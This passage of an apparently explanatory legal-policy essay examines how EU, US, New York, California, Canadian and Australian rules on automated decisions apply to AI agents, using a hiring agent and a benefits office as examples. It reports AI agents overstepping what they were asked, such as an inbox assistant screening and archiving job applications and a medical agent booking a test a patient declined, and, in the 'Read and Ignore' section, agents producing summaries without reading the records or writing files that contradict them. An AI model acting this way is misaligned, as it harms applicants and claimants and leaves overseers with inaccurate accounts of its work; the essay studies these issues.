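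Article 86 gives no right to a human review or a different outcome, and how much detail "main elements" requires is unclear. If an employer tells the warehouse manager that "an AI system assisted in comparing applications with the requirements", it has described the system's role but explained very little about the refusal. A meaningful explanation would have to mention the requirement of three years at a logistics company, because that is why the application failed.

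The right also depends on a classification the applicant cannot control. If a provider wrongly exempts its agent, the employer will believe it owes nobody an explanation. The applicant could search the EU database for the product and complain to the authority, but would first need to know which product the employer used.

It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The 2026 amendment did not postpone the article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right probably does not take effect until then. For an agent that benefits from the grace period, it may not take effect until the agent's design changes significantly. An applicant could still argue that Annex III's listing of recruitment is enough for the right to apply now.

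### Behaviour chosen at run time

Critics object that the Act was written for products whose makers know in advance what the products will do. Nannini and colleagues summarise earlier scholarship arguing that the Act assumes a discrete product, a stable level of risk and fixed roles for the companies involved. Agents fit these assumptions less well when they adapt, delegate work and combine tools.

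They conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Drift means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in use. For example, the hiring agent might record that a recruiter reinstated three candidates from large companies. Fifty vacancies later, it might favour candidates from large companies for every vacancy, and nobody could tell when this began or why. The provider cannot test or document such behaviour in advance. It also cannot easily tell whether the change is anticipated adaptation or a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment.

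The argument is sound for that kind of agent, but it covers fewer agents than it may seem to. Even if an agent is unpredictable, an auditor can see what it did and compare that with other vacancies, provided the agent starts each vacancy without memories of the last one and saves the criteria it wrote. The definition in Article 3(1) also shows that the legislature expected some autonomy and adaptiveness. A provider has to set limits in advance and keep good records, which is demanding but possible.

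Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with an inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is good advice because an agent's tools limit what it can do, even when it chooses its own steps. The researchers also propose sorting actions by domain, business process and type of decision, so that each action the agent takes inherits the legal rules and risks attached to its type. The level of human oversight would then depend on those rules and risks and on live information, such as the model's confidence. Two refusals could need different oversight if the model's confidence was much lower for one of them.

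A list of the systems an agent can access doesn't show how the agent will use them. Suppose a manager asks a general assistant to clear an inbox that contains 60 unsolicited job applications. The assistant sorts them into "promising" and "no reply needed" and archives the second group. It has therefore screened applicants, although the seller has consistently excluded recruitment as a use and the manager only wanted a tidy inbox.

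A purpose test is hard to apply to this case. The assistant evaluated candidates, but neither the seller nor the employer intended it to, and it is hard to say that the manager modified its purpose under Article 25. A regulator could argue that the employer accepted this use by giving the assistant access to the mailbox, but that comes close to replacing intended use with foreseeable use. The applicants in the archive would have a better chance under the GDPR, which makes the employer responsible for how its tools process their data even if nobody intended to recruit.

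## Definitions in procurement and government-use rules

Many governments now have rules for their own purchase and use of AI. The duties fall on the public body that buys or uses the system, and other officials usually check compliance. Several of these rules apply at purchase, so a public body may have to classify a general-purpose agent before anyone knows what staff will ask it to do.

### "High-impact" AI in US federal agencies

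The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' budgets and management for the White House, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) governs how they buy it.

Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on civil rights, housing, employment or access to critical government services, among other things. The test is how much the output influences the decision, and the threshold is fairly high. The output need not be the only principal basis, but a summary that an official barely used would not qualify. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight,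 so a person's approval does not by itself exclude it.

The definition is harder to apply to an agent, which produces many outputs in reaching one decision. OMB tells agencies to evaluate the AI's "specific output", so an agency could examine each output separately and find that none was a principal basis for the decision.

The memorandum's account of risk fits agents better than its definition does. The account covers cases in which an application "silently declines to take an action" and cases in which officials do not know how far AI influenced a decision. An agent that leaves a document out of a file could cause both. But the account triggers no duties. An agency could recognise the risk and still conclude that its agent is not high-impact because, under a footnote, AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result.

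OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions about who gets or keeps critical benefits. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. But read literally, the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. It establishes that benefits are important enough for the use to count as high-impact, which few people would dispute, but leaves open how much the agent contributed to the decision.

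Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment and complete an impact assessment that an independent colleague reviews. They must also train operators, monitor results and, when appropriate, offer human review and appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and since April 2026 they have had to stop any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements. Small certified pilots are exempt, and a chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

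None of this helps a claimant in court, because the memorandum does "not create rights or obligations for the public". A claimant has to rely on other law, such as the ordinary right to appeal against a refusal.

### What counts as buying AI

M-25-22 has a narrower scope. It excludes any "common commercial product" with AI built in, and gives word processors and map navigation as examples. Agencies must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests text is probably exempt, unless an agency would use it primarily for its AI functions.

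This test was easier to apply when AI in a word processor meant spelling correction. An office suite may now include an agent that can read a whole folder and write a decision based on its contents. Because the suite still has substantial non-AI purposes, the purchasing rules might not cover the agent. They would cover the same agent if it were sold separately, since AI is its main purpose.

If a purchase is covered, the agency must identify "reasonably foreseeable use cases" and, as far as practicable, determine whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. The contract must then ensure compliance with M-25-21 for those uses. The rules apply to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025 and to renewal options that agencies exercise after that date, so an older licence can come up for review when it is extended.

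The two memoranda also differ slightly in how they describe "high-impact AI". M-25-22 adopts M-25-21's definition, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision, but then describes it as AI whose output is "the primary basis". If an agent's assessment and a caseworker's interview carry equal weight, the assessment can be a principal basis but hardly the primary one. The wording in M-25-21 should prevail because M-25-22 refers to it for the definition.

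A third memorandum covers language models whatever their use. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, mainly concerns accuracy and ideological bias. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that vendors must supply system documentation, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to give feedback. A benefits office could at least learn from the acceptable use policy that its vendor never intended the model to assess claims. Models under a free, open-source licence are exempt, though OMB wants agencies to check them against M-25-21 before use. Agencies had to update their policies by 11 March 2026, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

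In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the legal definition stayed the same because the order defines the new term by reference to an existing statutory definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Existing statutes, regulations and contracts also remain unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley (2026, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*). The definition could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). California's governor responded by ordering state agencies to keep the old term.

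### New York, California, Canada and the EU

New York briefly had a much stronger law on paper. The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)*, which the governor signed in December 2024, required meaningful human review and impact assessments for certain government functions. *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, as preserved on Public.Law, would have made agencies stop using a system if an assessment found discriminatory results. Public.Law lists the section as "Effective and Repealed July 1, 2025".

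New York replaced these duties in February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. State agencies must now publish a list of tools that "materially automate or replace human decision-making" about employment. The state must also keep an inventory of AI systems that may "directly impact the public". These include systems that would "control, have a material impact on, or meaningfully influence the outcome" of activities affecting people's safety, welfare or rights, and the law gives eligibility for government benefits as an example. New York therefore uses something close to a replacement test for the employment list and an influence test for the inventory.

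A second New York act, signed in December 2025, requires impact assessments and disclosure by government agencies (BillTrack50, *NY S07599*, 2025). A bill that the State Senate received in January 2026 would amend the rules again and extend the disclosure of employment tools to counties, cities and school districts (New York State Senate, 2026).

California requires its Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The law covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. It also covers systems that agencies only propose to buy or use, so it can apply before a contract exists. But the system must issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. An agent's finding that a claimant is ineligible is a classification, but a summary of the claimant's file may not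 count as simplified output. A benefits office could also argue that a fixed income limit leaves its caseworkers no discretion.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker in administrative decisions by federal departments. Before a system goes into production, the department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and must update the answers if the system's functions or scope change. Because the definition includes systems that only assist, there is usually little need to argue about how much the official contributed. It also covers simple rule-based programs, which the US memorandum on AI use leaves out.

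The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI bind a supplier only if the public buyer chooses to include them in the contract. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The buyer describes the system's intended purpose in an annex, whereas under the EU AI Act the provider does. Having the buyer write the description helps if the buyer knows what the agent is for, but the buyer gains little from a description as broad as "general office support".

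### A benefits office and its assistant

Suppose a benefits office buys 2,000 licences for an office suite because it needs email and word processing. The suite includes an AI agent, and the contract does not mention claims. Three months later, caseworkers start using the agent to gather the documents on a claim, assess whether the claimant is eligible and draft the decision letter.

One claimant lost half his working hours in March. The agent finds last year's tax return but misses the employer's letter about the cut, concludes that his income is too high and drafts a refusal. The caseworker finds the draft convincing and signs it.

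If the office is a US federal one, M-25-22 probably never applied, because the agent came inside a common commercial product. If the office had bought the agent separately, it would have had to consider foreseeable uses. It should have expected this use, because caseworkers who have an assistant could plausibly use it on their cases. An "ordinary" licence does not settle whether M-25-22 applies.

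M-25-21 can still apply, because it covers AI that agencies use, however they bought it. The eligibility assessment most clearly triggers it, since the caseworker adopted that assessment as the main reason for refusal. It is less clear whether gathering the file does. If the caseworker had decided personally but had seen only the documents the agent selected, that selection would in practice also have been a principal basis for the refusal. An office could reply that the documents were the basis and the agent merely fetched them. Drafting the letter is clerical if the caseworker has already decided, but here the draft contained the decision.

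The office should have completed its tests and impact assessment before deploying the agent for this purpose, but there was no deployment in the usual sense. One caseworker tried a request, it worked, and colleagues copied it. M-25-21 treats a major change in the "context, scope, or intended purpose" of AI as a significant modification, which avoids the European argument about whether a prompt can change a system's purpose. However, the office can apply that rule only if someone notices the change.

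The table moves the same office to different governments.

| Rule | When it would apply | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing, M-25-22 | at purchase if the agent is a separate product, probably never if it is part of the suite | contracting officer |
| US federal use, M-25-21 | when caseworkers rely on the agent's assessment | chief AI officer, if the office reports the use |
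| New York's inventory | arguably from the purchase, because the system "may" affect the public | the state's technology office, if the agency describes the use |
| California's inventory | when caseworkers use the agent's finding, if the decision is discretionary | Department of Technology, through its survey of agencies |
| Canada's directive | before caseworkers use the agent on real claims | the department's managers |
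| EU model clauses | never, if the office accepted the vendor's standard terms | nobody under the clauses |

New York's wording applies to the agent earliest, but on that reading it also covers almost every general assistant that a state agency buys. An inventory based on it would soon contain hundreds of similar entries, and the few uses that matter could be hard to find.

In an EU country, the office would still have to comply with other laws even without model clauses. The AI Act lists evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, and public bodies will have to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before using them. Those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and an office that regards the agent as word-processing software may not realise that they apply to it.

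The caseworkers know about the new use but may see it as help with typing. Their supervisor notices only that decisions are faster. The vendor may be able to see what kind of work the agent does, but its contract gives it no reason to report this. OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring vendors to announce new AI features. That would help if the agent was added in a software update, but not if staff found a new use for an existing feature.

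The claimant sees an ordinary letter with an official's name on it. If he appeals and sends the employer's letter again, the appeals officer may correct the result and blame a careless colleague. Someone would notice the pattern only by comparing many appeals or looking at the agent's logs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how federal agencies should decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are official records. If the office keeps the caseworkers' requests as records, an auditor can later find out when they began asking about eligibility.

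### What public inventories show

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most federal agencies to inventory their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the inventory. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Those figures do not show how many of the uses were agents, and they predate most of the agents now on the market.

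California's first inventory shows that self-reporting can be unreliable. In 2025 the Department of Technology reported that none of the nearly 200 state bodies it had asked used a high-risk automated decision system. The news outlet CalMatters questioned this, because state agencies had used tools to score prisoners on their risk of reoffending and unemployment claims on their risk of fraud. Some agencies may have thought that their tools did not "assist" a decision enough to count. As with New York City's hiring law, an outsider cannot tell whether an agency read the definition narrowly or failed to report a system.

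Those were established scoring systems with their own names and contracts. A caseworker's saved instruction has neither, so an inventory is even less likely to include it. The benefits office might truthfully list its agent as "office assistant, drafts and summarises documents" without disclosing that the documents include refusals of benefits.

Staff also use these tools before managers have settled the rules. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) cites a survey of UK public-service professionals in which 45% said generative AI was used in their area of work and 32% said there was clear guidance on it.

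### Testing an agent on the office's own records

*Read and Ignore* also offers a test that public bodies could run before buying an agent. Kozachek and Srivastava built folders of records for four public-service tasks: allocating a city's participatory budget, planning hospital staffing, assembling a college course catalogue and monitoring waterways. Each folder contained problems that an attentive employee could find and address, such as an overdue review or mismatched figures. A specialist in each field checked that the folder was realistic.

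The ten models were GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5-Air, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-8B. Each model worked through every folder 15 times under each of four instructions, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. Three instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Another 600 runs used a vague request like one a busy manager might type.

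| Instruction | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 90% | 19% |
| Write a short summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

"Produced something" means the agent wrote a file or set itself a task. The middle row covers nine models because one had been replaced by a newer version.

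The last row is worrying for the benefits office, whose caseworkers give explicit tasks. In half of those runs, the agent never opened the main records it was supposed to summarise. Some models may have thought they were being asked to describe the folder's contents, which they could attempt from the file names. The rate could be lower for requests to assess someone's eligibility, which are harder to misread in that way, but a fluent letter is still poor evidence that the agent read the claim.

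Some files the agents wrote contradicted the records, for example by citing the wrong budget figure. This happened in only 1.4% of open-ended runs, but most runs produced no file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the most useful work and also made the most errors of this kind. Under the vague request, it worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. An office that tests only whether an agent gets work done could easily prefer it to a less productive agent that makes fewer errors.

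Most of these models are small or more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The test may also make the agents look too passive. In about a third of open-ended runs they stated that they needed an instruction. A good assistant would have asked for one, but the test gave them no way to ask a person a question.

The comparison between test environments is more likely to hold for newer models. Kozachek and Srivastava compared these results with 1,000 runs in a nearly empty folder. The models that produced the most in one setting mostly did so in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.79, but the correlation for reading the records was only 0.19. The empty folder had only two files to read beyond the introductory ones, so reading there could hardly have predicted much. A vendor's general demonstration has the same weakness if it lacks the kind of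 files caseworkers use.

The researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. Legal and data-protection requirements had narrowed the field to European candidates such as Apertus-8B and Mistral Small. The university counted contradictions, invalid actions and attempts to probe the system's limits as failures, and marked candidates down for generic filler. It chose Mistral Small, which wrote little but made none of the recorded contradictions. This is a sensible way to buy an agent, but even a careful test before purchase can miss the task the agent will end up doing. In this case, the education folder concerned a course catalogue, not advice to applicants.

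### Australia's plans for automated government decisions

On 20 July 2026 the Australian government asked its attorney-general to develop a federal framework for automated decisions by public agencies, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The framework is separate from the duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies, which begins on 10 December. When it made the announcement, the government had not decided which systems to include, whether contractors would have to comply, what explanations people would get, how they could appeal or who would supervise the agencies.

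Australia has a particular reason to define automated decision-making carefully. Between 2015 and 2019, the robodebt scheme averaged welfare recipients' annual income across fortnights and demanded repayment when the result did not match the earnings they had reported, though many of the debts did not exist. In 2023, a royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions.

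Robodebt used simple arithmetic. OMB's memorandum on AI use, M-25-21, excludes systems whose behaviour follows only human-defined rules, so a framework created in response to robodebt would not cover robodebt if it defined AI the same way. Canada's directive would cover both robodebt and the agent in the benefits office. An agency can also pay a company to process claims, and the company's staff can use an agent of their own. OMB's purchasing memorandum excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use, although M-25-21 covers AI used on an agency's behalf.

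### Checks at purchase and at each new use

An agency that runs its check before purchase can still decline to buy, so it can demand access for testing, usable logs and a say over new features. It may get none of these halfway through a three-year licence. One check also covers all 2,000 users, including those who would never think to ask for approval.

Its weakness is that the buyer has to guess how staff will use the agent. If the benefits office lists everything staff might do with a general agent, the list will include high-impact uses, as would almost any other office's list. If it considers only the uses it has planned, it will miss the caseworkers' idea. Agencies and vendors also struggle to work out when in a purchase to assess risks and impacts, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation.

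By the time the office puts the agent to a new use, it has much better information, including which instructions the caseworkers give and which files the agent can open. It can run the agent on 100 closed claims, compare the results with the correct decisions and check specifically for missing documents. Here, that test would have had a fair chance of revealing that the agent favours tax returns over letters from employers.

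The staff time needed for assessments depends on what counts as a new use. If one assessment takes 40 hours and employees find 50 new uses a year, assessing them all would take 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time job. Employees would also wait weeks for permission to do harmless tasks such as reformatting a table. Some would stop asking, and the office would then know less about what its staff do.

For a use as large as the benefits decisions, though, 40 hours is a small fraction of the time saved. If the agent saves 20 minutes on each of 6,000 claims a year, it saves 2,000 hours, and the assessment takes 2% of that. An agency could therefore let staff use the agent freely for most office work and require an assessment before anyone uses it on a benefits claim. OMB already encourages agencies to streamline approval for closely related uses with similar risks, so the agency would not need a separate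 assessment for every type of benefit.

The office would still need a way to find out what the agent is being used for. The most practical time to ask is probably when someone requests access to the case files for the agent, because technology staff have to approve the connection. This check takes little effort and doesn't depend on a caseworker recognising a legal category. It fails if caseworkers can download a file and upload it to the agent themselves, so the office would also have to review a sample of the agent's logs from time to time.

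## Whether the definitions should be rewritten for agents

A public body that assesses each new use of its agent still has to work out which uses the law covers, and most of the legal definitions were written before these agents existed. Some lawyers think courts and regulators can apply the existing wording to agents. Others want a legal definition of an AI agent, or would attach duties to refusals and records regardless of how automated the decision was. Meanwhile, the EU is rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, mainly to cut the cost of compliance.

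### Reading the existing definitions for their purpose

The 310 people whom the hiring agent filtered out have a good claim under Article 22, although nobody wrote it with language models in mind. The CJEU has accepted that a step before the final outcome can be a decision, and regulators disregard token approvals. California's privacy agency confirmed, without adding a new term, that its rules cover agents. Broad wording has also lasted well, since the idea behind Article 22 goes back to a French act of 1978.

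*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further, arguing that the long-standing general law on torts, contracts, due process and crime "stands as ready to govern today's technological change" as it was to govern earlier kinds. That law would help few of the people affected by automated decisions. The warehouse manager has no contract with the employer, and a careless refusal is not normally a tort. Due process could help the benefits claimant, because it binds public bodies. The argument would also count against Article 22, which is a special rule for computers.

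The main difficulty with reading a definition for its purpose is that its wording still limits what it can cover. Suppose the recruiter opens all 400 CVs and then follows the agent's ranking. The rule was partly meant to prevent deference to computers, so its purpose suggests that it should apply here. But a court that read "solely" as "largely" would be rewriting the law. Courts also take a long time to settle what a definition means. The GDPR had applied for more than five years when the CJEU decided SCHUFA, and until then lenders and credit agencies had to guess how its definition applied to them.

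A defender of the existing wording could answer that new statutes are no quicker. Colorado passed a detailed act in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect, whereas a regulator can publish guidance within months. This argument works for vague words such as "meaningful", but guidance can do little about a word that is clear but too narrow.

### Privacy law or AI law

A newer version of the argument is that the right definitions already exist in privacy law. In *The ADM moment*, published on 30 November 2026, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min gives two reasons why privacy law will govern AI agents better than AI statutes will. The first is that AI statutes regulate systems as they enter the market, while privacy law applies each time someone processes personal data. An agent whose behaviour depends on its latest instruction will often do things that nobody considered when it entered the market.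 One example is the assistant that sorted job applications while clearing a manager's inbox. The GDPR applied as soon as it opened the first application.

This contrast is slightly overstated, because the AI Act also gives deployers duties while they use a high-risk system, including the duty to explain certain decisions. Checks before a system is released, such as the required testing for bias, can also help people whom privacy law hardly protects because they never learn that an agent's search missed them.

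An article in the National Law Review makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the GDPR is static because controllers have to state, when they collect data, what they will use it for. The article argues that these rules about purpose become meaningless because agents generate their own intermediate steps.

That complaint is too strong for the hiring example. The employer knew from the start that it was collecting applications to fill a post. It did not know the selection criteria, but a purpose does not have to include every step towards it. The complaint fits a general assistant with a memory much better, because the assistant can use what it learned in one task in another. Even there, the controller has some control. Osmond and Jego point out that an agent can reach only the data and tools that someone has given it, so an agent that reads more than it needs usually has too much access.

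Min's other reason is that AI statutes and privacy law involve humans for different purposes. He argues that AI statutes provide for human oversight because machines make mistakes, so the case for it will lose force as AI becomes more accurate than people. Privacy law's rules on automated decisions rest on self-determination and would remain valid even if the machine were nearly always right.

The history supports him in part. The European Commission had two reasons for the rule, which were people's interest in having a say and the worry that people would defer to computers. An accurate machine reduces the worry about deference, but people still have an interest in having a say. It is also unclear what a rejected applicant gains from a review by a recruiter who judges worse than the agent.

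The best reply is that applicants often want to dispute the rule itself, not how well the agent applied it. An agent could apply a ban on career breaks with perfect accuracy. Accuracy is also hard to define in hiring, because nobody learns how the 380 would have done in the job. However, this reply also supports the AI Act's approach, since the Act's oversight rules are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as to catch errors, so the difference between the two kinds of law is smaller than Min suggests.

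### A legal definition of an agent

The fullest argument for a definition comes from Osmond and Jego. They took documentation from six developers (Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta), extracted what the companies agree on and used it to judge the eleven descriptions of agentic AI in their survey. They found four recurring mistakes:

- describing software as if it deliberated, as when a European Commission report attributes "judgment calls" to agents
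- requiring several agents, as the EU's data protection supervisor does when it reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates others
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree, as in the AI Act's "varying levels of autonomy"
- describing stored text as learning, as guidance from New South Wales does, although the underlying model normally stays the same while people use it.

They conclude that regulators end up governing agents' apparent reasoning, when they should look at the instructions, access permissions and surrounding code that determine what an agent can do. Their practical advice is sound, because a regulator can check whether an agent had permission to send letters but not what it "thought" of an applicant.

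The survey is weaker evidence about the law. Only one of its eleven sources, the AI Act, is binding legislation. The others are mostly guidance and frameworks, but include an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. The survey includes no laws on automated decisions, such as Article 22, Colorado's act or California's privacy regulations, so it does not show that those laws fail to cover agents.

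Two of the four mistakes also matter less in law than in engineering. Osmond and Jego say that a model running in a loop differs in kind from one that answers once, so it is a mistake to describe autonomy in "levels". But an agent that asks before sending each refusal can run in the same loop as one that sends 380 without asking, and the applicants would care about the difference. Likewise, if a hiring agent stores a note that the recruiter likes candidates from large companies, its choices change even though its model does not. A rule that requires a new assessment when behaviour changes should apply in that case.

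One proposed definition shows how hard it is to rewrite the definitions for agents. It describes a system that pursues goals by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" with minimal human intervention, while adapting its behaviour to human feedback. "Perceiving" and "planning" describe mental activity, "minimal" is a matter of degree, and adapting to feedback sounds a lot like learning.

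*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers different evidence that something is missing. It scores six regimes on how far each reaches eight layers of an AI system. The regimes are the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, China's AI rules, US federal and state law, and an international management standard. A layer scores 0 if no provision reaches it, 1 if only indirect rules or voluntary guidance do, 2 if a general duty does, and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty does.

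The four older layers (source data, retrieval, model and output) averaged 1.9, while the four that matter most for agents (memory, the agent itself, action and feedback) averaged 1.0. The agent layer averaged 0.3, and four of the six regimes scored zero on it. According to the paper, no instrument defines how one system hands a task to another or what authority an agent has to act.

They call the scores their own reading, "not a measurement", and explain each one so that readers can change it. One change would be to add the GDPR, which has no column in the book's table. Article 22 is at least a general duty that applies to decisions, so on the book's scale it would raise the EU's score for action from 1 to 2, and its average for the four agent layers from 1.0 to 1.25. The scores are also a poor guide to how well a regime protects anyone. NIST's framework is voluntary, yet it has the highest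 average on those layers of any regime in the table, at 1.2.

This gap exists where several agents from different companies pass work to one another. It is less relevant to the hiring example, in which one employer uses one agent and is responsible for all of it.

#### Whether a technical definition would last

A definition that is accurate today could soon create a loophole. For example, New York City's requirement of "simplified output" described recruitment software well when the city wrote it, but it probably excludes free-text summaries.

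The obvious definition of an agent, a system that chooses its own steps, would be just as easy to avoid. An employer could fix the order in advance and have a language model filter the 400 applications first, then summarise, rank and draft letters. The software would no longer choose its steps, but the same 310 people could lose out for the same reasons. Osmond and Jego themselves warn that if regulators reserve the term for the most advanced systems, simpler agents get a safe harbour.

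Supporters could reply that a legislature can give a regulator the power to update a definition. They could also use the definition only to add duties, such as limits on tool access, and leave the rules on decisions as they are. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act does something similar for software that concludes contracts for consumers. A definition used this way would do limited harm if it became dated, because systems it did not cover would still be subject to the general rules.

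### Duties that do not depend on automation

Discrimination law has never depended on how automated a decision was. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, explains that European law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage, even if no one intended it. He gives the example of a British medical school that sorted applicants in the 1980s with a program based on its earlier admissions decisions. The staff who made those decisions had been biased against women and people from immigrant families, and the program reproduced the bias.

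A claim of this kind would not depend on whether an admissions officer had read every file. Likewise, if the rule against career breaks excludes many more women than men, the employer has to justify it, however carefully the recruiter worked.

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* has tested how far this reaches. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's recruitment software. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims based on discriminatory effect to proceed because Workday could be the employers' "agent" in the old legal sense of someone to whom a business delegates a task. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

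The case matters for AI agents because the judge saw no good reason to treat software that rejects applicants differently from a person who does. If that reasoning holds, the seller of a hiring agent could be liable along with the employer, and neither could use the recruiter's click as a defense.

Discrimination law protects only certain groups, so it doesn't help the warehouse manager. Claimants also have to show a disproportionate effect on a group, which is difficult when each sees only one refusal. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that an employer can defend a practice as objectively justified, which makes outcomes hard to predict.

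Credit law avoids both limits by regulating the refusal itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The federal consumer finance agency confirmed in 2022 and 2023 that this duty covers decisions made with complex models. It withdrew those statements in May 2025, but the duty is in the statute, so it did not change. A similar rule for hiring would give the manager a reason without an argument over what "solely" means.

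The book also proposes records that follow a decision from the source data to its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another and a note of where each instruction came from. In one of its examples, a medical agent reads a note that the patient declines further testing and books a test anyway. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether the instruction came from a doctor, the patient's file or the agent itself.

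The strongest objection to duties without an automation threshold is that they would apply to everyone. A café owner who personally reads 12 CVs would owe applicants the same reasons as a company that uses an agent to reject thousands of people. Software may also warrant stricter rules, because it can apply one bad criterion to every vacancy at once, while a prejudiced manager affects only their own applicants. A legislature could exempt small employers or short lists of applicants, though any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary.

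Records help only if somebody reads them, and a log of 50 steps for each of 400 people would contain 20,000 steps. Complete logs would also store a great deal of personal data about applicants and about how the recruiter works. It would probably be enough to keep the criteria, each person's result and a list of the files someone opened.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

The main current reform follows none of these proposals. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act to reduce businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The AI Act changes are in force, but the GDPR changes are still under negotiation.

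One of the Commission's two proposed changes to Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule that controllers may make such decisions only under listed conditions. The conditions would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but the change could affect interpretation, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission less strictly.

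The other change has more practical effect. It would let a controller rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, soon pulled back from the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the change's apparent removal in March. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the Cypriot presidency, explained that the new draft kept the existing prohibition with limited exceptions, as several governments had demanded.

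The note moved the second change to a recital, which clarifies that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observes that much of what survived of the GDPR reform had also been moved to recitals by June. Recitals can influence a court but do not bind it as articles do.

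Under the recital in the 21 May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), controllers should also choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. This means comparing one program with another, without having to consider whether a recruiter could have read the applications. By 11 June, the presidency's list of the simplifications in its GDPR text, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), did not mention Article 22.

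The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the governments want to make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection. According to *KI*, a page by the Austrian privacy group noyb, Ireland had taken over the presidency in July and proposed further changes in favour of AI companies. The spring drafts are therefore only a rough guide to what the Council will defend on Article 22.

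Members of the European Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and cookie provisions by October, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The final wording will depend on negotiations between Parliament and the Council.

The Commission's proposal and the Council's drafts of spring 2026 change when an automated decision is allowed, but not what counts as one. They leave "decision" undefined and keep both the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and the threshold of legal or similarly significant effects.

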